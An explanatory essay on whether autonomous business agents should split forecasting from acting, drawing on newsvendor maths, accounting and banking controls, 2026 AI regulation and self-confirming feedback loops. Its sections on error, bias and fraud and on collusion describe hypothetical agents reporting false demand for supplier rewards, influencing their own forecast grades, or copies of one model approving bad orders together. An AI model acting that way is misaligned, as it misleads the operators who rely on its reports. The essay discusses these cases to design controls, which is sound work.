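# Separating the forecaster from the executor in autonomous business systems

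## How forecasting and acting form a loop, and what it means to split them

An autonomous business system is software that makes recurring business decisions, such as how much stock to buy, what to charge or whom to lend to, and carries them out without a person approving each one. Every such decision rests on a prediction, stated or not. A shop ordering bread must guess how many customers will come tomorrow, and a lender approving a loan must guess whether the borrower will repay. These systems can be built from AI agents, which are programs, today usually based on a large language model, that can take steps such as sending an order or a payment. In the simplest design, a single agent makes the prediction and then acts on it. The alternative is to give the two jobs to different agents. A forecaster predicts what will happen, or what would happen under each possible action, and an executor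 chooses the action and carries it out. Accountants and bankers have long divided duties among people in a similar way, though their reasons may not apply to software.

Such systems were running real businesses in 2026. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the agent Luna handles inventory, pricing, hiring and dealings with vendors at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop set up by the startup Andon Labs. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a network of agents that runs three small digital businesses. A human owner still sets the direction of those businesses and approves the most important decisions, so autonomy is a matter of degree. A dashboard that predicts sales for a human buyer falls outside the definition, because the buyer still places the order.

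### One turn of the loop

For example, a shop's agent might order sandwiches every morning. The shop pays 2 for each sandwich, sells it for 5 and throws away any left at closing time. Demand, the number of customers who want a sandwich that day, is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30, and one day's demand doesn't affect the next.

The agent starts with a forecast. Suppose it keeps a tally of thirty past days, ten at each level of demand, and so gives each level a probability of one third. It acts on the forecast by ordering 20 sandwiches. The day is slow and only ten customers come, so the shop takes in 50 against a bill of 40 and throws away the other ten sandwiches. The agent then scores itself by comparing what it predicted with what happened. Finally, it updates the tally to 11 slow days out of 31, which raises the probability of a slow day from 33.3 to 35.5 percent, and uses the new probability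 to choose the next morning's order.

That last step closes the loop, and it matters because the action affects what the agent observes. If 30 customers had come, the shop would have sold its 20 sandwiches and turned 10 people away. A till that records only sales would have shown 20, and an agent that learns from the till alone would have put the day in the wrong column of its tally. Enough mistakes like this can lead to a self-confirming plan, one whose actions produce data that match its forecast even though the forecast is wrong.

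### Why the shop orders 20

The newsvendor problem is to choose how much perishable stock to order before demand is known. It is named after a newspaper seller, who must buy the day's papers before the first customer arrives. The mathematics appears to go back to 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out how much cash a bank should hold to cover unpredictable withdrawals.

The solution comes from asking whether one more sandwich is worth buying. It costs 2 for certain and brings in 5 only if somebody wants it, so it pays for itself when the chance of selling it is above 2/5, or 0.4. The shop should therefore keep adding sandwiches until the probability that demand is no greater than the order reaches 0.6. In general, with price p and unit cost c, the best order is the smallest quantity q for which

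P(demand ≤ q) ≥ (p − c) / p.

The fraction on the right is the margin divided by the price, here 3/5. The rule is therefore to order the 0.6 quantile of demand, which is the smallest quantity that demand stays at or below with probability at least 0.6. In the shop, demand is at most 10 with probability 0.33 and at most 20 with probability 0.67, so the quantity to order is 20. Each of the 11th to 20th sandwiches costs 2 and sells two days in three, so it brings in 3.33 on average. Each of the 21st to 30th also costs 2 but sells only one day in three, so it brings in 1.67 on average, less than it costs.

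| Order | Profit if demand is 10 | Profit if demand is 20 | Profit if demand is 30 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30.00 |
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 43.33 |
| 30 | −10 | 40 | 90 | 40.00 |

An agent that knew each day's demand in advance would earn 60 on average, 16.67 more than the best order earns without that knowledge. Only a better forecast could recover any of that difference. A bad order reduces earnings further, and ordering too little loses more than ordering too much. Ordering 30 every day loses another 3.33, while ordering 10 every day loses another 13.33.

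An agent's order is a poor guide to its forecast. Under the rule, the agent orders 20 whenever it puts the chance of a slow day below 0.6 and the chance of a busy day at or below 0.4. An agent that wrongly ruled out busy days, and thought demand equally likely to be 10 or 20, would place the same order and earn the same profit as one with the correct forecast. Somebody who looked only at the orders would not learn of the mistake, at least until the cost of a sandwich changed.

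The same ambiguity appears when profits fall. In newsvendor experiments, people tend to chase the previous period's demand. An agent that did this by ordering whatever customers wanted the day before would earn 37.78 a day in this shop, about 5.6 less than it could. Profit alone does not show whether the agent's forecast gives too much weight to yesterday or the forecast is sound and the ordering step ignores it.

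### Grading a forecast by itself

To tell the two apart, the shop needs a way to grade the forecast that does not depend on profit. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading probability forecasts. Under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. The best-known example is the quadratic rule that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, such as "thirty customers will come today", the forecaster reports a probability r. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not.

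Suppose the forecaster's actual belief is q. Its expected penalty is then

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it vanishes only when r equals q. If the true chance of a busy day is one third, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.222. Reporting one half raises it to 0.25, and reporting zero, which means a busy day is impossible, raises it to 0.333. Some plausible penalty formulas don't favor the honest report. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the report and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.444 for the honest report and 0.333 for a report of zero, so the forecaster would do best by reporting zero.

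A combined agent, one that is both forecaster and executor, can violate the proviso about affecting the outcome. The sandwich order doesn't change how many customers come, but it does cap sales, so if the shop grades forecasts against sales, an agent that also sets the order can influence its own grade. Pricing violates the proviso more directly, since the price changes how many people want a sandwich. The forecaster then has to supply conditional forecasts, one for each price the executor might choose, and each day the shop can check only the forecast for the price it charged.

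### Five things a split can separate

Giving the two jobs to different agents ("the split") can mean several things. At minimum, one agent writes the forecast and another places the order. The agents may also work from different data. The forecaster might read door counts and weather reports but never see the supplier's discount offers, while the executor reads prices and stock levels. They may also have different objectives, with the operator training or instructing the forecaster to be accurate and the executor to make money.

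The forecaster and executor may also have different scorers. A scorer is whoever keeps the record of outcomes and computes the grade. The scorer is easy to confuse with the objective, but a forecaster told to be accurate still depends on the executor for its grade if the executor keeps the only sales log. Finally, the two agents may run on different models. Copies of the same model tend to make mistakes on the same cases, known as correlated errors, so a copy that reviews another copy's work may add little.

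An operator can give the forecaster and the buyer separate roles but the same model, data, objective and evaluation. Suppose the shop's operator starts two sessions of the same language model and instructs one to forecast and the other to buy. Both sessions read the same till records and have orders to maximize the shop's profit, and the operator grades both on the same weekly profit report. If the till records omit the customers who left without a sandwich, neither session has any record of them. If the model tends to underestimate Friday demand, the buyer will probably find a low Friday forecast reasonable.

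A business that uses several agents has not necessarily separated forecasting from acting. Fortune (2026) described the Andon Labs businesses as having a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, which divides the work by department. A procurement agent that predicts sales and then buys the stock still combines both roles. An operator can also leave those roles combined and separate only the grading of forecasts. For example, a shop's agent may forecast and order while the owner counts the queue and grades the forecasts against that count.

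### Error, bias and fraud

How much a split helps depends on what is going wrong. An error, in the narrow sense, is a miss with no consistent direction and no motive. PBS News Hour reported that another Andon Labs agent, which manages a Stockholm cafe, sometimes orders far too much bread and on other days misses the bakeries' deadline. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs thought the likely cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once earlier orders drop out of that window, the agent orders as if it had never placed them. Checking a complete ledger before each order would address that cause, but adding a second agent with the same gap in its records would not.

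Bias is a consistent error in one direction, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the sandwich agent is instructed to treat every empty shelf as a failure and is told nothing about waste. Its forecasts may drift upward until they justify an order of 30, which costs the shop 3.33 a day. A separate forecaster whose only objective is accuracy would not have that reason to forecast high. But bias can also come from the data. If the forecasts are too low because the sales log omits customers the shop turned away, the forecaster needs a different log, and changing its objective won't help.

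Fraud is a knowingly false report for gain. For example, the agent might order 30 a day because the supplier rewards volume, and report strong demand to justify the purchase. Whether software does anything "knowingly" is contentious, but a workable test is whether the agent's own records or reasoning contain a different estimate from the one it reported. Fraud is the usual target of separation of duties, the accounting control under which no single party can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Splitting the roles can help here even if the forecaster is no more accurate than the executor, as long as the order cannot go out without a figure that the executor did not write. It helps much less if the two agents collude.

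### The case for two agents and the case for one

The argument for the split is that whoever places the order influences the data that come back, may influence how the forecast is graded, and may have a stake in which forecast is made. A forecaster that cannot place orders can record a probability before the event, and outsiders can later check it against what happened.

However, a good order depends on both the forecast and the costs, and the split puts an interface between them. The interface is whatever the forecaster hands to the executor, such as a single number or a full probability distribution. If the sandwich forecaster hands over only the average, 20, the executor happens to order correctly. But if the cost of a sandwich fell to 1, the newsvendor fraction would rise to 0.8 and the right order to 30, which the executor couldn't work out from the average alone. Handovers also take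 time and sometimes fail. Stanciuc describes how a growth agent and an engineering agent at one of Skyfall's businesses passed the same website update back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access to make the change. The system eventually rewrote its own rules and now has a coordinating agent to settle such disagreements. Neither agent was a forecaster, but a forecaster and an executor could stall in the same way over a disputed number.

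A business deciding whether to split them has to weigh the harm from the errors, biases and frauds that a separate forecaster would prevent or expose against the harm from losing information and time in the handover. It also has to work out which of the five things must differ between the forecaster and the executor before the forecaster can expose anything.

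## What accounting and banking controls separate

Separation of duties is much older than software, and an ordinary payment shows how it works. Suppose the sandwich shop has grown enough to employ office staff. It orders 20 sandwiches a day at 2 each, so its supplier invoices it for 280 every week. Accountants divide the work of paying that invoice into four jobs.

Authorization is deciding that the shop owes the money. The person who decides compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, and approves 280 only if all three match. Custody is control of the money. Whoever has access to the bank account sends the 280, but only after somebody else has approved it. Recording is entering the payment in the ledger, the shop's own record of what it paid and why. Reconciliation is comparing that ledger with the statement that comes straight from the bank.

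Combining any two of these jobs makes a particular fraud easy. An employee who both approves and pays invoices can invent a supplier and send it money. One who holds the money and keeps the ledger can take 100 and record it as a purchase of napkins. One who approves invoices and keeps the ledger can pass an inflated invoice from a friend's company and spread the excess over accounts that nobody reviews. A bookkeeper who also reconciles the ledger with the bank statement can conceal their own false entries. Reconciliation also reveals honest mistakes. If a bookkeeper types 820 for 280, anyone who compares the ledger with the statement will find a difference of 540.

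However, none of these checks would catch a bad forecast. If the buyer overestimates demand and orders 30 sandwiches a day, the order, the delivery note and the invoice all show 420 a week. The approver signs, the payment goes out, and the ledger matches the bank statement, but the shop earns 3.33 a day less than it could.

### Separation of duties in computing

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the idea its best-known form in computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of "separation of privilege", a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. When different parties hold the keys, one accident or one dishonest party is not enough to open the lock. They had programs in mind as well as people, so the principle can reasonably be applied to software agents. The benefit depends on the keys being independent.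 If each key has a 1 in 100 chance of being stolen, and the two thefts are unrelated, an intruder gets both 1 time in 10,000. If a single theft yields both keys, the chance is still 1 in 100.

David Clark and David Wilson based a computer security model on bookkeeping in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Users can change important data only through approved procedures. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations, each consisting of a user, a procedure and the data that procedure may access, and refuses everything else. Somebody must certify that the list as a whole separates duties properly, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Every procedure also writes to an append-only log.

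For the sandwich shop, the list might have three entries:

- (forecaster, record a forecast, forecast log)
- (executor, place an order, order book)
- (owner, record the queue count, demand log)

The executor can't write to the forecast log or the demand log, so it can't revise a forecast after a bad day or fill in the count that the owner uses to grade the forecast.

Clark and Wilson also distinguished records that agree with one another from records that agree with the world. Software can test for the first, but they relied on separating duties for the second, because a person who can order, receive and pay for goods can pay a fictitious company for a delivery that never comes, and the books will still balance. A forecaster's records can also be consistent but wrong without any fraud, as when the till shows 20 sales on a day when 30 customers came.

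### Independent validation of models

Lending and trading involve much more forecasting than paying an invoice does, and banks have three controls on them that come closer to separating the forecaster from the executor.

A bank's model might estimate that 2 percent of a group of applicants will default. The developers who build the model are in effect the forecasters. Lending staff or lending software use its estimates to approve and price loans. Validators examine the model's assumptions and data, normally before its first use, and later compare its estimates with how many borrowers defaulted.

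Until 2026, the main US statement of this practice was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on April 17, 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the OCC's parallel bulletin the same day.

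The old and new texts treat independence differently. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally to be people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. The regulators named separate reporting lines and well-designed pay as ways to support that. The text now in force, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge" by objective experts, who need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get a model changed. But under the new text, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure", and conflicts of interest between developers and validators are addressed only through clear roles and accountability. In 2023, by contrast, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, made independent validation one of its five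 principles for managing model risk.

The US text is also only guidance. The agencies won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices, and they expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also encourage the people who build a model to work with the people who use it. Users can help with testing, and business managers can question an estimate that surprises them. This is sensible, but it reduces the separation between the forecaster and the executor.

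Even independent validators can compare estimates with outcomes only for the loans the bank made, because applicants it turned away leave no repayment record.

### Independent checks on traders' valuations

Banks hold bonds and derivatives that may not trade for weeks but must be valued every day, which amounts to predicting what a buyer would pay. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, allows traders to supply these daily values themselves. A unit independent of the dealing room must then verify the prices, or the pricing model's inputs, at least once a month. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation sets the same monthly minimum and requires the checker to be independent of anyone who benefits from the trading book.

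Suppose a trader values bonds at 95 percent of their 10 million face value while other dealers quote 88 percent. The bank's assets look 700,000 larger than they are, and the trader's bonus may be larger too. A checker who collects outside quotes will find the difference, whether the trader was careless, optimistic or lying.

The trader still forecasts and trades, but a separate office at the bank makes the final decision on what the position is worth. This control therefore separates only the scorer from the trader. The scorer also needs separate data. When a bond has no quotes or recent trades, the scorer may have to use a model that relies on the trader's own assumptions, which makes the separate office much less useful.

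### Limits set outside the trading desk

Share-trading algorithms often forecast a short-term price movement and send the order themselves, which makes them combined agents. Regulators have allowed this combination but limited the orders that can reach the market. The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must generally keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen them to suit an algorithm.

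The EU's 2017 standards for algorithmic trading require firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. For example, if the reference price is 100 and the permitted band is 5 percent, the system rejects an order to buy at 112, whatever the algorithm predicts. Firms must also separate the trading desk from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorized trades.

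Whoever sets that band doesn't need to predict tomorrow's price, so limits are easy and quick to set, but coarse. A cap of 40 sandwiches a day would stop an order for 400, and a similar cap could have stopped the Stockholm cafe's agent from buying far too much bread. The cap wouldn't stop a shop from ordering 30 every day when it should order 20.

| Control | Who forecasts | Who acts | Who checks | What the checker can do |
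|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | Model developers | Lending staff or software | Validators | Reject the model, restrict its use or ask for changes |
| Valuation checks | The trader | The trader | A unit outside the dealing room | Correct the recorded value |
| Trading limits | The trading algorithm | The same algorithm | The broker or the risk function | Block the order |

### How far the analogy goes

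Of these controls, only model validation involves a forecaster and an executor in different jobs. Even there, the jobs are probably separate more because building statistical models is a specialist trade than because of any worry about conflicts of interest. When regulators have written about independence, they have meant the validator's. In trading, the same person or program makes the forecast and acts on it, so a trader who expects a bond to rise is allowed to buy it.

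Classic separation of duties in accounting and banking stops one party from completing a transaction and then concealing it. This makes it a good precedent for having someone other than the executor do the scoring and keep the records. It is a much weaker precedent for assigning forecasting and execution to separate agents, because the practice mostly serves a different purpose.

But the lack of a precedent isn't strong evidence against the split either. Banks may leave forecasts with traders because a second set of human forecasters would be expensive and slow, and because much of a trader's judgment is hard to write down. A second software agent costs far less than a second employee and can log a probability before every order. Accounting practice can't settle whether the logged probability is any good, or whether the executor loses something by not making the forecast itself.

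### What carries over to software agents

Restrictions on access carry over best to software agents. An agent without the supplier's password can't place an order, and software can enforce this more consistently than an office where colleagues share keys. The restriction fails if the operator gives both agents the same credentials, or if the forecaster can get the executor to place any order it requests. Logs that nobody can edit also carry over, and so does reconciliation against an outside source such as a bank statement or the owner's count of the queue.

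Fear of punishment doesn't reliably carry over from human employees to agents. A clerk who forges an approval risks losing a job and going to prison, which deters many people even before any control stops them. An agent has no salary or liberty to lose. Its operator can retrain it or shut it down, but whether that prospect changes its behavior depends on how its developer trained it, so an operator shouldn't rely on it. Punishment therefore has to deter the people and companies that deploy the agent. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that a joint foresight paper from UK regulators makes clear that none of them will accept "my agent did it" as a defense.

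Collusion also works differently among people than among copies of one model. A dishonest clerk has to approach somebody who may refuse and report the offer, and then has to share the money. Clark and Wilson suggested making this harder by choosing at random who performs each step. If 1 clerk in 20 would join a fraud, a randomly chosen approver would refuse 95 percent of the time. Random choice does little when the approvers are twenty copies of one model with the same instructions, because they would probably all approve the same bad order without conspiring.

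An agent's objective and its scorer play the role that pay plays for human validators. In one respect this is an improvement, because an operator can read an agent's instructions but not an employee's motives. However, the agent's behavior also depends on its training, which the operator usually didn't carry out and can't fully inspect.

Another banking practice may work better with software than with people. US bank supervisors have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off, because a fraud that needs daily attention to stay hidden tends to surface when somebody else does the job. A shop could hand its ordering to a different model for two weeks at little cost. If the usual agent's forecasts looked accurate only because of how it ordered, they might stop looking accurate during that time.

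### Regulators on AI agents in 2026

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published its expectations for agentic AI on November 24. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an AI agent.

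These duties concern the firm and leave open how it divides work among its agents. The FCA comes closest to the line between forecaster and executor when it considers who needs its permission to operate. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) describes the issue as arising when an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. A forecaster with no power to act may still fall under the rules, because Albu lists financial advice among the activities that may need authorization, and a forecast for each possible action can come close to a recommendation.

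On its general page about AI, the FCA rules out extra regulations for AI and relies on existing frameworks. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

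Existing methods may still need to change. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, reports that an FCA review of AI in retail finance identifies a need to shift away from validation at the point of deployment. For example, if a supplier replaces a language model a few months after the bank approved it, the original validation is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

In the United States, the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the April guidance on models, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to rely on their own risk management for such systems and said they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled this gap on November 4 with a framework for bank examiners. (Following an executive order, the OCC now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The term doesn't imply abilities beyond human ones.)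 State supervisors, who oversee about 79 percent of US banks, had acted earlier. In September, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group had published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

The OCC's framework (2026) ties the strength of controls to the harm an agent could do. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Uses with more serious consequences may call for tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight and more independent validation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds that a bank may document who or what can invoke an agent, which data and systems it can reach and what actions it can take. Such a record would closely resemble Clark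 and Wilson's list of permitted combinations. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, and none of its sixteen components separates forecasting from acting.

The exclusion in the April guidance has an odd consequence for a large bank choosing between one agent and two. If a conventional statistical model makes the forecast and a language-model agent acts on it, the guidance on validation and outcome checks covers the forecaster. If the language-model agent does both jobs, that guidance doesn't cover the forecast, and examiners can apply only the looser November framework.

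## How a plan produces data that confirm its own error

Comparing forecasts with outcomes, as a bank's validators do, is a fair test only if the plan doesn't affect which outcomes anyone can observe. The sandwich shop's plan does affect them, because the till can't record more sales than the number of sandwiches the shop ordered. An agent that reads sales as demand will base its next order on a figure that is too low.

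### The shop's orders fall from 20 to 10

Suppose the agent reviews its order once a month. It averages the month's daily sales, takes that average as its forecast, and orders that many sandwiches a day for the next month. Demand is still 10, 20 or 30 with equal probability. For any order q between 10 and 20, the shop sells 10 on a slow day and q on any other day, so average sales, and therefore the next order, are

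(10 + 2q) / 3.

The table starts from the best order, 20. For simplicity, fractions of a sandwich are allowed, and each month has equal numbers of the three kinds of day.

| Month | Daily order (also the sales forecast) | Average daily sales | Forecast minus sales | Expected daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 43.33 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 2.2 | 38.89 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 35.93 |
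| 4 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 33.95 |
| Limit | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 30.00 |

Every month the order moves a third of the remaining distance to 10. An agent that averaged its whole history would approach 10 more slowly.

The forecast becomes more accurate as the business does worse. When the shop orders 10 sandwiches a day, it sells exactly 10 every day, so an agent that gave ten sales a probability of 100 percent would have a Brier penalty of zero. But the shop turns away ten customers a day on average and earns 13.33 less than it could. The agent is learning from recorded sales, not trying to manipulate its score.

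Averaging is a crude way to choose an order. The newsvendor rule, which orders the 0.6 quantile, does better even on sales data. When the order is 20, sales are 10 a third of the time and 20 otherwise. The 0.6 quantile of those sales is 20, so the rule correctly keeps the order at 20. But it would also keep an order of 15 or 10, both of which are too low.

Bad luck can also push the order down. If the agent looks only at the last ten days, there is a 7.7 percent chance that six or more of them were slow, in which case the rule cuts the order to 10. From then on the till records ten sales every day, so the rule never raises the order again. With 36 such reviews a year, the chance that the agent gets stuck at 10 within the year is about 94 percent.

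An order that is too high produces data that reveal the error. If the agent orders 30 sandwiches, the till records every customer's purchase and some sandwiches go unsold, so the agent can see that it should order fewer.

### Airlines and the spiral-down effect

Airlines face a similar problem when they decide how many seats to reserve for full-fare passengers. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyzes how a standard method can make those decisions steadily worse.

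The method is Littlewood's rule, from 1972. Holding back one more seat gives up a certain sale at the cheap fare, f₂, for a possible sale at the full fare, f₁. The airline should keep adding protected seats until the probability that they cover full-fare demand reaches 1 − f₂/f₁. This is the newsvendor rule again, with the lost cheap fare as the cost of a unit.

The rule assumes that a fixed number of people want full-fare tickets, whatever else is on sale. In practice, some travelers will pay the full fare if they must but buy a cheap ticket if one is available. When the airline releases more cheap seats, these travelers switch to them and full-fare sales fall. The airline reads the fall as weak demand, protects fewer seats on the next flight, and so releases still more cheap ones.

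*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009), a student thesis that restates the 2006 results, gives an example small enough to compute by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 travelers want to fly. All would pay 400 but prefer the 100 ticket. The airline starts by reserving every seat for the full fare, so all 50 pay 400 and the flight earns 20,000. Because it sold 50 full-fare tickets, the airline reserves 50 seats on the next flight. The other ten sell for 100 each, and revenue falls to 17,000. By flight 257, all 50 travelers pay 100, and the flight earns 5,000.

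The decline is slow because the airline uses the 0.75 quantile of its entire record. The protection level drops only when three quarters of all past flights had full-fare sales at or below the new level, so each drop takes about four times as long as the one before. An airline that started with good settings might notice little wrong for dozens of flights.

The decline also depends on spare seats. With 60 travelers for 60 seats, the protection level in this example never moves, and with 70 travelers it climbs until everybody pays the full fare, so the same wrong model can help or hurt. Cooper and colleagues also analyzed a case in which full-fare sales vary from flight to flight around the current protection level, following a normal distribution. In that case, protection falls if the cheap fare is more than half the full fare and rises if it is less. They acknowledged that a normal distribution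 is unrealistic here, but cheap fares above half the full fare are common.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, simulated a more varied market. The plane had 100 seats, and the cheap fare was 70 percent of the full one. On average, 50 travelers would buy only cheap tickets, 50 would buy only full-fare tickets and 50 were flexible. The best protection level was 95. Without updates, the airline's mistaken model would have chosen 70. When the airline updated the level after every flight, it fell toward the worst value in all ten simulated runs. Those figures imply revenue per flight of roughly 96 full fares at the best level, 91 under the mistaken model without updates, and 71 at the worst level, so most of the loss came from the updates.

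Missing data cause the shop's problem, because its order keeps some customers out of the till's records. The airline's problem can occur without missing data. In Eijken's example, the airline counts every traveler, including any it turns away, but the decline still happens because the protection level changes what customers buy.

### Applicants who never get a loan

When the shop sells out at 10, it at least knows that ten people came, but a lender that turns an applicant away learns nothing about whether that person would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a rule in which the lender scores each applicant, accepts those at or above a threshold, and observes repayment only for the people it accepted. Bail decisions have the same structure, because a court can find out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases them.

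Suppose a lender breaks even at a default rate of 8 percent and believes that 12 percent of people with short credit histories would default, when the true figure is 5 percent. The lender rejects them all, so it never makes the loans that could reveal its mistake. If it had made the opposite mistake, expecting 5 percent when the truth was 12, it would have made the loans, lost money and discovered the error.

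The accepted loans can be misleading too. Suppose the lender accepts people with short histories only when their incomes are high, and only 4 percent of those borrowers default. A model trained on these loans could rate short histories as safe in general. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) note that this bias affects both the training and the evaluation of a credit model. They tested a way of inferring how rejected applicants would have behaved and found that it had only modest potential to improve the model. Correcting the evaluation was much more promising.

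Insurance investigators have a similar difficulty because they learn whether a claim was fraudulent only by investigating it, and they usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this strategy can stop an insurer from ever learning what fraud looks like.

### A model can stay accurate and do harm

A prediction can also do harm by leading someone to withhold help that would have worked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because the treatment has serious side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival and gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But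 fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

Suppose the hospital has 100 slow-tumor patients and 100 fast-tumor patients. When it treated everyone, 70 of the slow-tumor patients and 50 of the fast-tumor patients survived six months. Without treatment, 70 of the slow-tumor patients would still survive, but only 30 of the fast-tumor patients would. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths within six months.

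Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy by discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the policy has widened the gap between the groups. Anyone monitoring it would think the model had improved.

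Their theorem covers only the case of one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome, and a model that uses a single yes-or-no feature doctors previously ignored. It assumes that doctors treated everyone or no one before deployment and afterward treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment never makes it less likely, the AUC will not fall after deployment. Under these conditions, the model does harm if doctors used to treat everyone and the group that loses treatment would have benefited from it.

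The opposite mistake is also possible. If doctors start giving a useful drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one, so the model's ranking looks worse. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw a policy that was saving lives.

Calibration, which measures whether events given a 50 percent chance happen half the time, is more informative here. The cancer model predicts 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 30 percent survive. In this setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment, or changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. A loss of calibration is therefore a sign that the model affected outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the model helped. Retraining can erase that sign, because a model fitted to the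 new data would predict 30 percent and be right for as long as the hospital withheld the treatment.

In a business, an agent might predict which customers will cancel and then stop offering those customers support. More of them would then cancel, and the predictions would look very accurate.

### Self-confirming equilibrium and performative stability

Two bodies of theory describe these situations, and they define the problem differently.

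The older idea is the self-confirming equilibrium from game theory (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when they all play their strategies. The beliefs can be wrong about situations that never arise.

The sandwich shop that orders 10 sandwiches a day fits this definition if we treat customers as the other player. An agent that believes 10 customers come every day does best by ordering 10, and it then sells 10 a day, as it expects. Its belief about what would happen if it ordered 20 is false, but it never orders 20, so its sales don't reveal the error.

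*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) calls such a false belief a superstition and explains why some last. If a government adopts a bad policy because of a false belief, the results give it reason to drop the policy. If the belief keeps it from trying a good policy, no new evidence appears. Likewise, the lender that is too optimistic sees evidence of its error, while the one that is too pessimistic does not. The longer-lasting error isn't always the more harmful one, since in the paper's model patient decision makers experiment enough to escape it, and adopting a bad policy can then do them more harm.

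Performative stability comes from machine learning. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its prediction error on a case Z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ*).

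In other words, retraining the model on the data that its own use produced would give back the same model.

When a bank charges riskier borrowers more interest, it makes them more likely to default. Suppose the default rate is 4 percent plus half the rate the bank forecasts. If the bank first forecasts 4 percent, 6 percent of borrowers default. It then retrains on that result and forecasts 6 percent, and 7 percent default. With further retraining, the forecasts approach 8 percent, where the forecast and the default rate are equal.

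Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining settles like this. For squared error, outcomes must move less than the forecast does. In the bank they move half as much, and in the shop they move two thirds as much for orders between 10 and 20. When outcomes respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a repeated cycle of retraining and new shifts in the data, in which the model in use is always somewhat out of date.

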